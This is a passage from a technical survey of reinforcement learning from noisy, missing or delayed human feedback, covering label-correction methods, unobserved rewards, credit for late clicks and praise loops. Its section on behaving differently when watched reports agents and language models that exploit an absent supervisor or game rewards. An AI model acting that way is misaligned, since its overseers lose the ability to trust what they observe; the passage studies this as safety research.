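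The agent could identify the trainers who were usually wrong only because it also received the game's true score. If there are only two possible actions, a trainer with C = 0.8 produces the same pattern of labels as a trainer with C = 0.2 would if the other action were right, so the labels alone could not have distinguished them.

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, also check feedback against a true reward, but separately for each action in each state. Their method, REPaIR, records the highest total reward of any episode in which the agent took that action in that state. If the action has been part of a successful episode, REPaIR keeps praise for it and turns criticism into praise. If every episode with that action went badly, it keeps criticism and turns praise into criticism. In unclear cases, it discards the feedback.

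REPaIR can catch errors that a single value of C can't describe. For example, someone who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend may give good advice in most positions but bad advice near the limits of a joint. In a simulated sorting task, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues varied the share of states with correct feedback from 0% to 100% and added REPaIR to three learning methods, including policy shaping. In most conditions, REPaIR did at least as well as more than half of the fixed levels of trust they tried. However, they had tuned its thresholds for the task.

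Both methods use a person's feedback to speed up learning on a task that the agent could eventually learn alone. They do not help when that person is the only source of reward.

### A few labels that someone has checked

A small set of trusted labels can take the place of a true reward. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) trains a classifier on a few dozen correct labels to predict whether the trainer will approve of an action. It then ranks new labels by how far they differ from the classifier's predictions. For an expected error rate of 30%, it keeps the 70% of labels that fit best. It also reverses some of the labels that fit worst, since the opposite of a wrong yes-or-no label is correct. Both the agent and the classifier then learn from the cleaned labels.

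The classifier has to keep learning, because an improving agent reaches situations that the original labels didn't cover. In a pole-balancing task with 30% wrong labels, a classifier that started with 25 correct labels and kept learning raised the share of correct labels in the filtered data to about 95%. Without further learning, the share fell over time.

Li and colleagues compared their method, CANDERE-COACH, with Deep COACH, which learns directly from the feedback. In pole balancing, Deep COACH still learned, though slowly, when 40% of the labels were wrong and feedback was unlimited. With limited feedback, it often failed. CANDERE-COACH did better with limited feedback in all three test tasks when 30% of the labels were wrong. At 40%, it was less stable and didn't reliably learn to land a simulated spacecraft.

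The method assumes that the error rate is known, constant and the same for "right" and "wrong" labels, and that each action in each state has only one correct label. Li and colleagues relaxed the requirement that the starting set be free of errors, and performance held up at 10% and 20% noise but declined at 30%. They used only scripted trainers. If a real person raised their standard, the classifier might classify labels that follow the new standard as errors and reverse them.

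*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates two error rates for each answer instead of assuming a single error rate: the probability that a good answer gets a bad label, 1 − h, and the probability that a bad answer gets a good one, f. The rates can differ between answers because people are likely to agree that an answer is bad if it gets a requested time wrong, but they may disagree about whether practical advice is better than sympathy.

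Most answers have only one label, so CleanRM has to estimate these rates from similar answers. A small network predicts the rates from the text, and CleanRM uses them to correct the labels as above, with (label − f)/(h − f). It compares the corrected labels with clean labels for answers of similar meaning and adjusts the predicted rates until the two sets match as closely as possible. Finally, it trains a reward model on the noisy labels, correcting for the estimated rates.

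Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the labels in three datasets clean and added errors to the rest. They used another reward model's predictions to make the probability of an error depend on the answer. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the clean labels and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
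| One error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a rate for each answer helped much more than using one rate for all answers. CleanRM's advantage over TrainRef, which also uses clean labels, was smaller, and several other methods had a lower average absolute error. Still, the better reward model also produced a better language model. When Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against the reward model for the PKU-SafeRLHF data, it scored 0.794 on the HarmBench safety test, compared with 0.665 without the correction. GRPO doesn't cancel the correction, because the correction changes how the reward model ranks the answers.

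The problem is probably easier in these experiments than in practice. A reward model generated the errors, so they may be easier for another model to learn than the mistakes of tired or misinformed people. The "clean" labels were the datasets' original ratings, which may also contain mistakes.

### Agreement without a trusted reference

If nobody can supply clean labels, a developer can ask several people and take the majority view. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority with probability

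$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. But if the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many there are. Most groups probably fall in between. Suppose that all the judges are fooled in 10% of cases and otherwise err independently, with each still right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 90%.

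Agreement can also reveal how reliable each judge is. If two judges are right with probabilities c₁ and c₂ and err independently, they agree with probability a₁₂ = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂). This can be rewritten as 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2c₁ − 1)(2c₂ − 1). With three judges there are three such equations, one for each pair, and together they give

$$(2c_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}$$

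If every pair agrees 68% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.36, so c₁ is either 0.8 or 0.2. The data can't show which, because three judges who are usually wrong agree as often as three who are usually right. Choosing 0.8 requires assuming that most of the judges do better than chance.

The calculation also assumes that the judges make errors independently. Three judges who share all their mistakes agree every time, so the formula gives them an accuracy of 100% even if they are right only 80% of the time. Differences in taste can make the estimate too low. The three experts who compared research reports had an agreement rate of 71.4%, which implies that each was about 83% accurate, but this is an underestimate if some of their disagreements came from different preferences.

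Any correction has to assume something about the errors. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that any agent can be misled if nothing limits how its reward can go wrong. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) assume only an upper limit on how many comparisons an adversary has reversed, and the loss they can't rule out grows in proportion to that limit. An assumption that held before training can also fail during it. If the table-cleaning robot learns to hide the crumbs, the rate of false clicks rises, and a correction based on the old rate will leave most of the unearned reward in place.

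## Silence: when no click arrives

The corrected reward turns every silence in the corridor into −0.07, which makes sense only if someone was watching and could have clicked. Suppose the table-cleaning robot finishes a table and no click arrives. The agent records a zero whether the person found the table dirty, found it clean and saw no need to comment (as some of Cobot's satisfied users apparently did), or was in another room.

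In some tasks that zero is accurate. A maze might give a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, so an untrained agent can wander for a long time before it receives anything but zeros. Researchers call such rewards sparse, because few of them differ from zero, though the agent sees them all. An unobserved reward is one that the behaviour deserved but the agent never received. More exploration will usually uncover a sparse reward eventually, but it may never uncover an unobserved one, because the agent learns nothing from doing the right thing while the person is away, however often it does so.

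### A useful task that seems not to pay

Suppose a task costs the agent 0.1 in energy and earns a click with probability 0.8 when someone is watching, but someone watches only one attempt in ten. An agent that counts silence as zero estimates the value of an attempt as

$$0.1 \times 0.8 - 0.1 = -0.02$$

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent gives up. If it counts only the attempts that someone watched, it estimates that an attempt is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and it keeps trying.

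If the agent discarded every silent attempt, only attempts with a click would remain, each worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and a careless method that pleases the person one time in five would look as good as a careful one. The agent has to discard only the silences from when nobody was watching, but a button alone doesn't record whether anyone was.

An agent that knows only how often someone watches can multiply each click by ten. The average is then 0.7 again, although the occasional reward of 10 makes the estimate fluctuate more. But this works only if people's attention doesn't depend on what the agent does. If people watch the robot half the time in the kitchen and a tenth of the time in the hall, a clean table in the kitchen gets five times as many clicks as one in the hall. With a single multiplier for both rooms, the robot learns to neglect the hall.

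### What a trainer means by silence

Programmers often code praise as +1, punishment as −1 and silence as 0. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out that this leaves the agent without guidance, since 0 is better than −1 but worse than +1. Whether the agent should keep its action or try another depends on the trainer's habits. Many dog trainers reward generously and rarely punish, so a withheld treat implies that the dog was wrong. If a trainer only punishes, silence implies that the action was right.

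The model of trainers that Loftin and colleagues published in 2015 covers both habits. Its parameters are the error rate ε, the probability μ⁺ of silence after an action the trainer judges right, and the probability μ⁻ of silence after one the trainer judges wrong. Silence therefore follows a right action with probability (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ and a wrong one with probability εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻. For a trainer who mostly rewards, with μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, these probabilities are 0.14 and 0.86. One silence then divides the odds that the action was right by about six, while an explicit reward multiplies them by 19. If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, so it gives no information about which occurred.

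Their algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) weighs the evidence for each action much as Advise does, but also counts silence as evidence. SABL needs μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance, while a second version, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit feedback has made the right action fairly clear in some situations, the agent can check how the trainer responded to right and wrong actions there and use that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere.

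Loftin and colleagues tested both with people who trained a cartoon dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran to one of the four edges. The trainer could reward, punish or do nothing. In 125 of 227 sessions with volunteers, the trainer responded to most right actions and ignored most wrong ones. Trainers responded to most actions, right or wrong, in 93 sessions and mainly punished in only six. However, some of the volunteers came from dog-training communities. Among paid online workers, 86% of sessions had frequent rewards and punishments, and only 11% consisted mainly of rewards. Whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference.

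In the first volunteer study, the dog learned all 12 responses in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% for a method that averaged the numerical rewards and ignored silence, and 19% for one that counted silence as zero. This version of SABL assumed μ⁺ = μ⁻, so it ignored silence too. Its advantage must have come from other differences, such as treating feedback as evidence about the right action and using only the trainer's last press after each action, which let people correct a slip. The second study isolates the value of silence better. In that study, the dog learned all 12 responses in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. Only 26 people completed a session. Most had trained dogs, so their silence was probably more informative than other trainers' would be.

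Simulations tested how misreading silence affects the agent's learning. On a 15-by-15 grid, the agent had to work out which of 192 policies a simulated trainer wanted. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | Ignores silence | Takes silence as disapproval | Takes silence as approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and punishes | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
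| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

An agent that ignores silence learns more slowly, and one that reverses its meaning can fail to learn at all. An agent that inferred the trainer's habits did almost as well as one that knew them, but the trainer's habits never changed in that comparison. Real trainers sometimes change theirs. One volunteer rewarded every correct response at first, then only some of them, at random, as the dog improved. Silence then no longer implied a mistake, but an agent that had inferred the earlier habit would still have interpreted it that way.

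He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, object that Loftin and colleagues' model treats all actions except the best one as equally wrong. People often praise an action that is nearly right, and they may stay silent because they are confused or because an action was "not bad". In He and colleagues' model, as an action gets further from the one the trainer prefers, the probability of praise falls along a bell curve and the probability of criticism rises. Silence has the remaining probability. They report better results than I-SABL with human trainers. But the model represents "not bad" poorly. In its formulas, the probability of silence either rises or falls steadily with distance from the best action, whereas a trainer who stays silent about mediocre actions would be silent most often at intermediate distances.

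A person with a single button cannot punish, but silence counts somewhat against an action if h is greater than f and the person was watching. At the corridor's rates (h = 0.8 and f = 0.05), silence has probability 0.2 after a right action and 0.95 after a wrong one, so each silence divides the odds that the action was right by almost five. If the person watches only one step in ten and the agent can't tell which, the probabilities of silence become 0.92 and 0.995. About 20 silences then provide as much evidence as one silence from a person who was certainly watching.

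### Separating the task from the person who watches it

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework that has a separate symbol for unobserved rewards. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *monitored* Markov decision process splits this into an environment, which is the task itself (such as the table and the cloth), and a monitor, which determines which of the environment's rewards the agent sees.

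The monitor has its own states, such as whether the person is in the room, and its own actions, such as calling the person over. It can also have its own rewards, usually penalties for taking up the person's time. After each step, the agent receives either the environment's reward or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved" and has no numerical value. Its goal is to maximise the sum of all rewards from the environment and the monitor, including those it never sees. The robot's task stays the same when the person leaves, because the person would still give the same rewards if they were there.

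An agent can eventually learn the best policy if it has some way of observing every reward. If even one reward always stays hidden, it may be impossible to know which policy is best. For that case, Kazemipour and colleagues use a worst-case rule in which the agent assumes that a reward it can never see is the lowest possible. In their illustration, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to an outcome that it will never observe, which could be a snake or a treasure chest. Under the rule, the agent goes to the gold, even if the chest is there.

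The rule works better for hidden dangers than for hidden successes. The lowest reward a clicker can give is 0, so under the rule, work that is never observed has the same value as it would if silence counted as zero. If nobody ever watches in the evening, and the agent treats evening cleaning as a separate situation, the penalty for using energy will be enough to make it stop cleaning then. An agent that treats a dirty table as the same situation at any hour can use the clicks it received during the day.

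### Paying to see a reward

The simplest monitor shows the reward whenever the agent accepts a query cost c, and only then. Schulze and Evans studied this setting in 2018, and *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) defines active reinforcement learning this way. The robot might query the person by fetching them to look at a table, and the cost would be interrupting them.

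A query is worth its price if the answer is likely to improve enough later decisions. Suppose the robot knows one cleaning method that is worth 0.5 per table. A new method is always worth either 1 or 0, and the robot considers both equally likely. If it tries the new method once and asks for the reward, it can keep the new method if it works and go back to the old one if it doesn't. Each later table is then worth an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With N tables to clean in total, the query gains

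$$0.25\,(N-1) - c$$

At c = 2, asking is worthwhile if there are at least ten tables. If the old method were worth 0.9, there would be less to gain, and the first trial would also lose 0.4 on average, so asking would be worthwhile only with at least 50 tables.

Mistaken clicks make a query less valuable. If the person clicks at the same rates as in the corridor, the robot will sometimes reject a good method or adopt a useless one. The average value of each later table then falls from 0.75 to 0.69, and asking once about the original choice is worthwhile only with 12 or more tables.

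These calculations are easy because the robot asks only once. In general, the value of one answer depends on which further questions the agent would ask after each possible reply. Krueger and colleagues note that calculating this value exactly is intractable even in multi-armed bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions and its situation never changes, so they propose and compare rules of thumb.

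A common rule of thumb in ordinary reinforcement learning is optimism. The agent gives anything untried a high value, tries it, and lowers the value if the reward is lower than expected. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows why this can fail when the agent must give up some reward to observe what it earns. In its example, the agent starts near the left end of a corridor that has a small coin at that end and a large coin at the other. It can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic agent goes to the nearer coin without pressing the button. It doesn't see the reward, so it keeps its high estimate and goes to the same coin again. It never presses the button because its estimates for both coins are already high.

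Parisi and colleagues' method, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, regularly sends the agent to the combination of state and action it has tried least. Kazemipour and colleagues' later algorithm is more selective and alternates between two kinds of episode. In an "optimise" episode, the agent acts on its current estimates, with a bonus for anything it has rarely tried. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries, but for an environment reward, that number includes only the tries on which the agent saw the reward. If the agent has never seen the reward for an action, it assumes the lowest possible reward.

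This pessimism would keep the agent away from rewards that it simply hasn't seen yet. In an "observe" episode, it therefore goes looking for them. It estimates how likely it could still be to see the reward after n failed attempts, using the upper limit

$$1 - e^{-b/n}$$

where the constant b sets how persistent the agent is. At b = 5, the limit is 0.39 after ten failures and 0.05 after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest in rewards that never appear. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes.

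Kazemipour and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of steps the agent spends following a policy noticeably worse than the best worst-case policy. The bound grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward. They also show, for a simpler problem, that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence, so learning from rarely seen rewards takes many steps however the agent explores.

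In one test, the agent had to reach a treasure chest worth 1 and avoid a snake worth −10. Some squares also had a reward of −10, but the agent could never see it. A button switched on monitoring, which subtracted 0.2 per step, and even then the agent saw the other rewards only 5% of the time. The new algorithm learned to go to the chest and avoid the hidden-reward squares, while Directed Exploration-Exploitation kept walking into them. Pessimism about hidden rewards was correct here because those squares did have the lowest reward. The agent needed about 30% fewer steps if it knew in advance how the monitor worked.

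The new algorithm did better than the older one on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and about equally well on the other five. All of the tasks were small enough for the agent to count how often it had tried each action in each state.

### From watched rooms to unwatched ones

A household robot meets too many situations for a table to list a reward for each. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) therefore replaced the table with a neural network that predicts rewards from what the agent sees. Their simulated robot waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid. Watering a dry plant is worth 1, watering a wet one −1 and spilling water on the floor −0.2.

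In the first experiment, the robot could ask to see its reward at any step, for a penalty of 0.2. The best policy is to ask while learning and then stop. An agent that counted unobserved rewards as zero never stopped asking, because watering a plant seemed to earn nothing unless it asked. An agent that learned only from the steps with visible rewards ended up asking whenever it watered. The agent with the reward-predicting network quickly stopped asking and kept watering plants.

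The second experiment showed rewards only in the left half of the room. Formally, no agent can solve this task, since watering plants on the right might be harmful. The network still applied what it had learned on the left, and the robot earned nearly as much in the right half. This worked because the plants were the same in both halves. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot had never seen this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though they looked different.

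To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar plants and disagree on unfamiliar ones. In the most cautious version, the training program repeatedly drew ten networks and improved the policy according to whichever predicted the worst result. The ordinary robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, slightly more often than it watered the familiar plants in the monitored half. The cautious robot watered that type about a fifth as often and still watered the familiar plants. But the monitored half also contained cacti, so the networks had learned that some plants should not be watered. They might not disagree about cacti if every plant they had seen needed water.

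### When the monitor is wrong

Both papers assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the correct reward or ⊥. Kazemipour and colleagues introduce this assumption to exclude pathological cases, such as a monitor that always returns 0. An unattended button is such a monitor because it sends the agent 0 instead of ⊥. The agent therefore can't apply the framework until something else, like a sensor in the person's chair, shows whether anyone is there.

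Even with such a sensor, a real clicker breaks the assumption, because a person who is watching still misses some successes and clicks for some failures. The algorithm does not guard against these errors. It gives an action the lowest possible value only until the first reward arrives, so a single accidental click can replace that value with the highest. The observe episodes make this more likely, because they repeatedly send the agent to places where it has never seen a reward. If h and f are known, a developer could correct the rewards from watched steps as before and mark the others as ⊥, but one accidental click would still have too much influence at first.

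### Behaving differently when watched

An agent that can tell whether someone is watching can learn to behave well only then. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test for this, the absent-supervisor environment, and compares the problem to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. The agent walks to a goal, and the shortest route crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Stepping on the tile brings a penalty only when the supervisor is present, but a score hidden from the agent counts the penalty every time.

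In the version of this world in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the detour is worth 41, and the shortcut is worth 47 without the penalty and 17 with it. The policy that earns the most observed reward takes the detour when the supervisor is present and the shortcut otherwise. It averages 44 in observed reward but only 29 in true reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards this policy, and Leike and colleagues report that the two standard learning agents they tested did not perform well on the hidden scores.

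Hiding the supervisor's presence would help in this case. An agent that couldn't tell whether the supervisor was present would expect 32 from the shortcut, the average of 47 and 17, and would take the detour. But if the supervisor were present in fewer than one episode in five, the shortcut would still be the better choice for the agent. Occasional checks deter an agent only if the penalty is large enough to make up for how rare they are.

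Monitored decision processes offer another solution. When the supervisor is absent, the environment reports no penalty, when it should report the penalty as unobserved (⊥). If the training program recorded ⊥ for those steps and filled the gaps with estimates from supervised episodes, stepping on the tile would carry a penalty of 30 whether or not the supervisor was present. The program would need to detect the supervisor's absence, but only to decide which rewards to learn from. This would fail if the supervised episodes didn't contain the data needed for an estimate, for instance because the agent never stepped on the tile during them.

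Language models fail this test differently. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version of the grid and a list of possible actions, without explaining the goal or the tile. All four preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 in hidden reward. With a penalty of 30, that gap is about what we would expect if it crossed the tile in nearly every unsupervised episode. The models also took the short route when supervised, so the gap isn't evidence that they behaved better when watched. They may not have understood that the tile mattered, since they had no instructions about it and could look back only four steps.

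Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in several of the gridworlds. Training generally widened the gap between observed and hidden reward. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, since a model that can already find a rewarding route settles on it before trying the safer one. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem.

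## What a click refers to: delay, progress and changing standards

Even when someone is watching and clicks for a good reason, the agent has to work out what the click refers to. The person may have been responding to an earlier action, a step towards a goal, or an improvement on what the agent usually does. An agent that treats every click as a reward for its latest action can therefore learn the wrong behaviour, even if the person makes no mistakes.

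### Late clicks

Suppose an agent takes a new action every 0.2 seconds, and a click refers to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. This range is three actions long. If all delays in this range are equally likely and the click arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit and the three before it get a third each. If the click arrives 0.1 seconds later, halfway through the next action, the four previous actions get 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6 of the credit.

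An agent that gave all the credit to its latest action would be wrong every time. Spreading the credit gives the right action only a third of each click, but that action builds up more credit than the others over many clicks. When the table-cleaning robot makes a good stroke, the stroke gets a share every time, while the actions around it vary. If the robot always lifts the cloth straight after a good stroke, however, the clicks can't show which of the two the person liked.

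Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built this calculation into TAMER, the method that the Tetris-playing agents described earlier used. If an action began *a* seconds before the click and ended *b* seconds before it, its credit is

$$c = \int_b^a p(x)\,dx$$

where p(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds. The credit is thus the probability that the person meant that action. Knox and Stone set p(x) to zero below 0.2 seconds, because people can't react faster than that.

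TAMER uses the credits to train a model that predicts the person's reward for each action. Suppose it predicts rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for three actions. With equal credit, the combined prediction is their average, 0.3. A click worth 1 exceeds this by 0.7, so the update raises all three predictions. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores what might follow, which means its discount factor in the earlier formulas is 0. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before judging it, so the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards.

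They also found that the agent didn't need random exploration. If it does something unwanted, the trainer punishes it until the predicted reward for that action falls below that of another. This doesn't work with a single reward button, because the trainer can't punish and TAMER doesn't update its predictions when the trainer gives no feedback. If the model kept a separate prediction for each action, one false click could make the agent repeat a useless action until the person happened to reward a different one.

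In the original TAMER experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. On each person's third attempt, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. The closest competing method cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but its performance had dropped by the fifth and never recovered. Its developers rejected that version and reported one that cleared five lines in its third game and about 50 after 120 games. But TAMER's peak performance was far below that of a genetic algorithm, which cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

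Tetris gave trainers more than a second to judge each move. In the other task, Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that trainers' feedback came 0.2 to 0.6 seconds late. On average, the agents taught by 19 trainers did better in the first five episodes than a standard learner tuned for long-term results, and about equally well afterwards.

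### When the delay is uncertain or the person leaves

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, tested delay, missing feedback and a trainer who leaves early. Their agent learns two sets of values, one from the environment's reward and one from the person's feedback. It picks the action with the highest weighted sum

$$\alpha_q\,Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,H(s,a)$$

where H is the predicted feedback, as in TAMER. The weight on feedback shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at each step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. Early on, the person guides the agent's exploration, and later the environment's reward takes over.

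The simulated person praised the agent for moving closer to the exit of a small maze and criticised it for any other move. Feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. A simpler agent, which added feedback directly to the environment's reward, learned faster than one without feedback only when there was no delay. DQN-TAMER handled the delay better, even though it wrongly treated the three delays as equally likely.

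Rarer feedback slowed every method and particularly hurt Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER that learns from feedback alone. When feedback stopped after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the environment. Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car using a camera pointed at a person's face, with a happy expression treated as praise and most others as criticism. The program misread about 15% of expressions, but the car still learned its way through a maze. The demonstration included no comparison, so it doesn't show how much the errors impaired learning.

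In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) replaced the button with a window where the trainer rates the agent continuously by moving the mouse up or down. Because the ratings are continuous, they could treat the delay as constant and shift all the ratings back by one second in two maze games and by two seconds in bowling. They chose these delays by trying the system themselves. The system adds each rating to the game's own reward. At the same time, a neural network learns to imitate the trainer so that it can supply ratings after the person leaves.

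Fifty people with no experience of the tasks trained agents for ten minutes, and training then continued for another ten on imitated ratings. In the maze games, where the agent had to find a treasure or catch a moving opponent, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than that of the same algorithm without feedback. In bowling, the methods performed about equally well. Trainers who did better on tests of spatial reasoning and reaction time tended to produce better agents. The strength of this relationship is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues give a correlation of 7.522, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

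Researchers disagree widely about how long the delay is. The GUIDE study's version of Deep TAMER kept the original range of 0.2 to 4 seconds in bowling but shortened it to 0.2 to 1 second in the mazes. The exact choice may not always matter much. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) compares ranges of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds in a navigation task and reports average success rates of 69%, 71% and 76%. The results varied so much between evaluations that these differences could easily be due to chance.

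### Clicks for progress

Clicks can mislead the agent even if they arrive on time and each one is deserved. Suppose a robot can walk around a ring of four squares, A, B, C and D, and the goal is next to D. The person clicks for each step towards the goal, from A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to the goal. If the robot goes from D back to A, the person does not click.

When the robot is at D, stepping onto the goal earns one click and ends the episode. Going round again earns nothing for the first step, then three clicks, and so on for ever:

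$$\frac{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3}{1-\gamma^4}$$

At γ = 0.9, this is about 7.1, so the robot gains much more by never finishing. Circling is the better choice whenever γ is above about 0.52. If the person could also take away one unit of reward for the step back to A, circling would still be worth 4.2. The penalty would have to be about 2.1 units for reaching the goal to be worth more than circling. In the corridor, the agent wandered because of accidental clicks, but here the person never presses the button by accident.

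Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops positive circuits. They expected them to be common because people tend to praise more than they criticize. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in earlier experiments, 45 had given more positive than negative reward in total.

To test the effect, Knox and Stone took the models of human reward that 19 trainers had produced in Mountain Car, and trained new agents to maximise the predicted reward with different discount factors. Each agent had 4,000 episodes, and each episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top. The agents got the worst possible result with all 19 models at γ = 1, and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. The five agents that Knox and Stone watched at γ = 1 were all driving in circuits. With every model, agents collected more predicted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, although they did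 worse at the task.

However, the trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0, and might have given rewards differently to an agent that looked further ahead. Earlier researchers had mostly avoided the problem by choosing low discount factors, apparently without noticing the pattern. Sophie, the simulated cook, had γ = 0.75, for example. How far ahead an agent looks also depends on the length of a step. One system used γ = 0.99 but acted every five milliseconds, so it discounted a reward one second away to about 13% of its value.

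The drawback of a low discount factor is that an agent that considers only the next reward can learn which actions a trainer prefers but not the purpose behind them. If something blocks its usual route, it can't plan another way to the goal. To let the agent look further ahead, Knox and Stone made the task continue after the goal in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* (2014), so that reaching the goal no longer cut off all future reward. In simple tasks, this reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. But when the learning algorithm updated the values of nearby states more often than distant ones, the excess of praise caused trouble even in tasks that never ended.

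### Do people really reward loops?

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people's feedback contains positive circuits. Participants trained a cartoon dog to walk along a path to a house without trampling the garden. They gave feedback after each step on a slider from an unpleasant shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). In the first experiment, 39 people judged separate moves that together covered every possible step. Ho and colleagues added up the feedback for a six-step loop that followed the path and returned through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of +1.20.

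The participants didn't think the dog was too short-sighted to exploit this. When asked, 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Yet only one person gave feedback that would have taught the task to an agent that adds up its rewards. Seventeen people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house, so an agent could have gained reward by pacing back and forth.

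In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog for eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it improved over the first five days and walked the loop on the eighth. By then, people were giving smaller rewards for correct steps, but 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total. Since the dog completed only one lap, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have changed their feedback if it had kept circling.

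Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards mainly to communicate which actions are correct. The results fit this view better than the idea that people give rewards for the learner to accumulate. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, a later article, develops the same contrast. The communication view doesn't explain why some people praised any step on the path.

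Experiments with simulated trainers can miss the problem. In the DQN-TAMER maze, every step changes the distance to the exit by one (ignoring walls), so any loop has as many steps away from the exit as towards it, and praise and criticism cancel out. They rarely cancelled out when people gave the feedback in the dog experiment. GUIDE used real trainers and γ = 0.99, but its maze games also subtracted 1 for every step. If ratings run from −1 to 1, even constant full praise can only cancel this penalty, so the agent can't gain reward by wandering.

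### Mistaking means for ends

Rewarding progress means rewarding something the person values only for what it leads to. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call this an instrumental goal, and they call something people want for its own sake a terminal goal. They show that even a small reward for an instrumental goal can produce the worst possible behaviour.

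Their example has three states, which the table-cleaning robot can illustrate. In the common state, the table is clean and the robot waits for someone to make it dirty. In the instrumental state, the robot wets the cloth and receives a reward of −1. In the terminal state, it finishes cleaning the table and receives a reward of M. It then returns to the common state, which it has only a small probability ε of leaving at each step. The robot can also stay in the instrumental state indefinitely and keep wetting the cloth.

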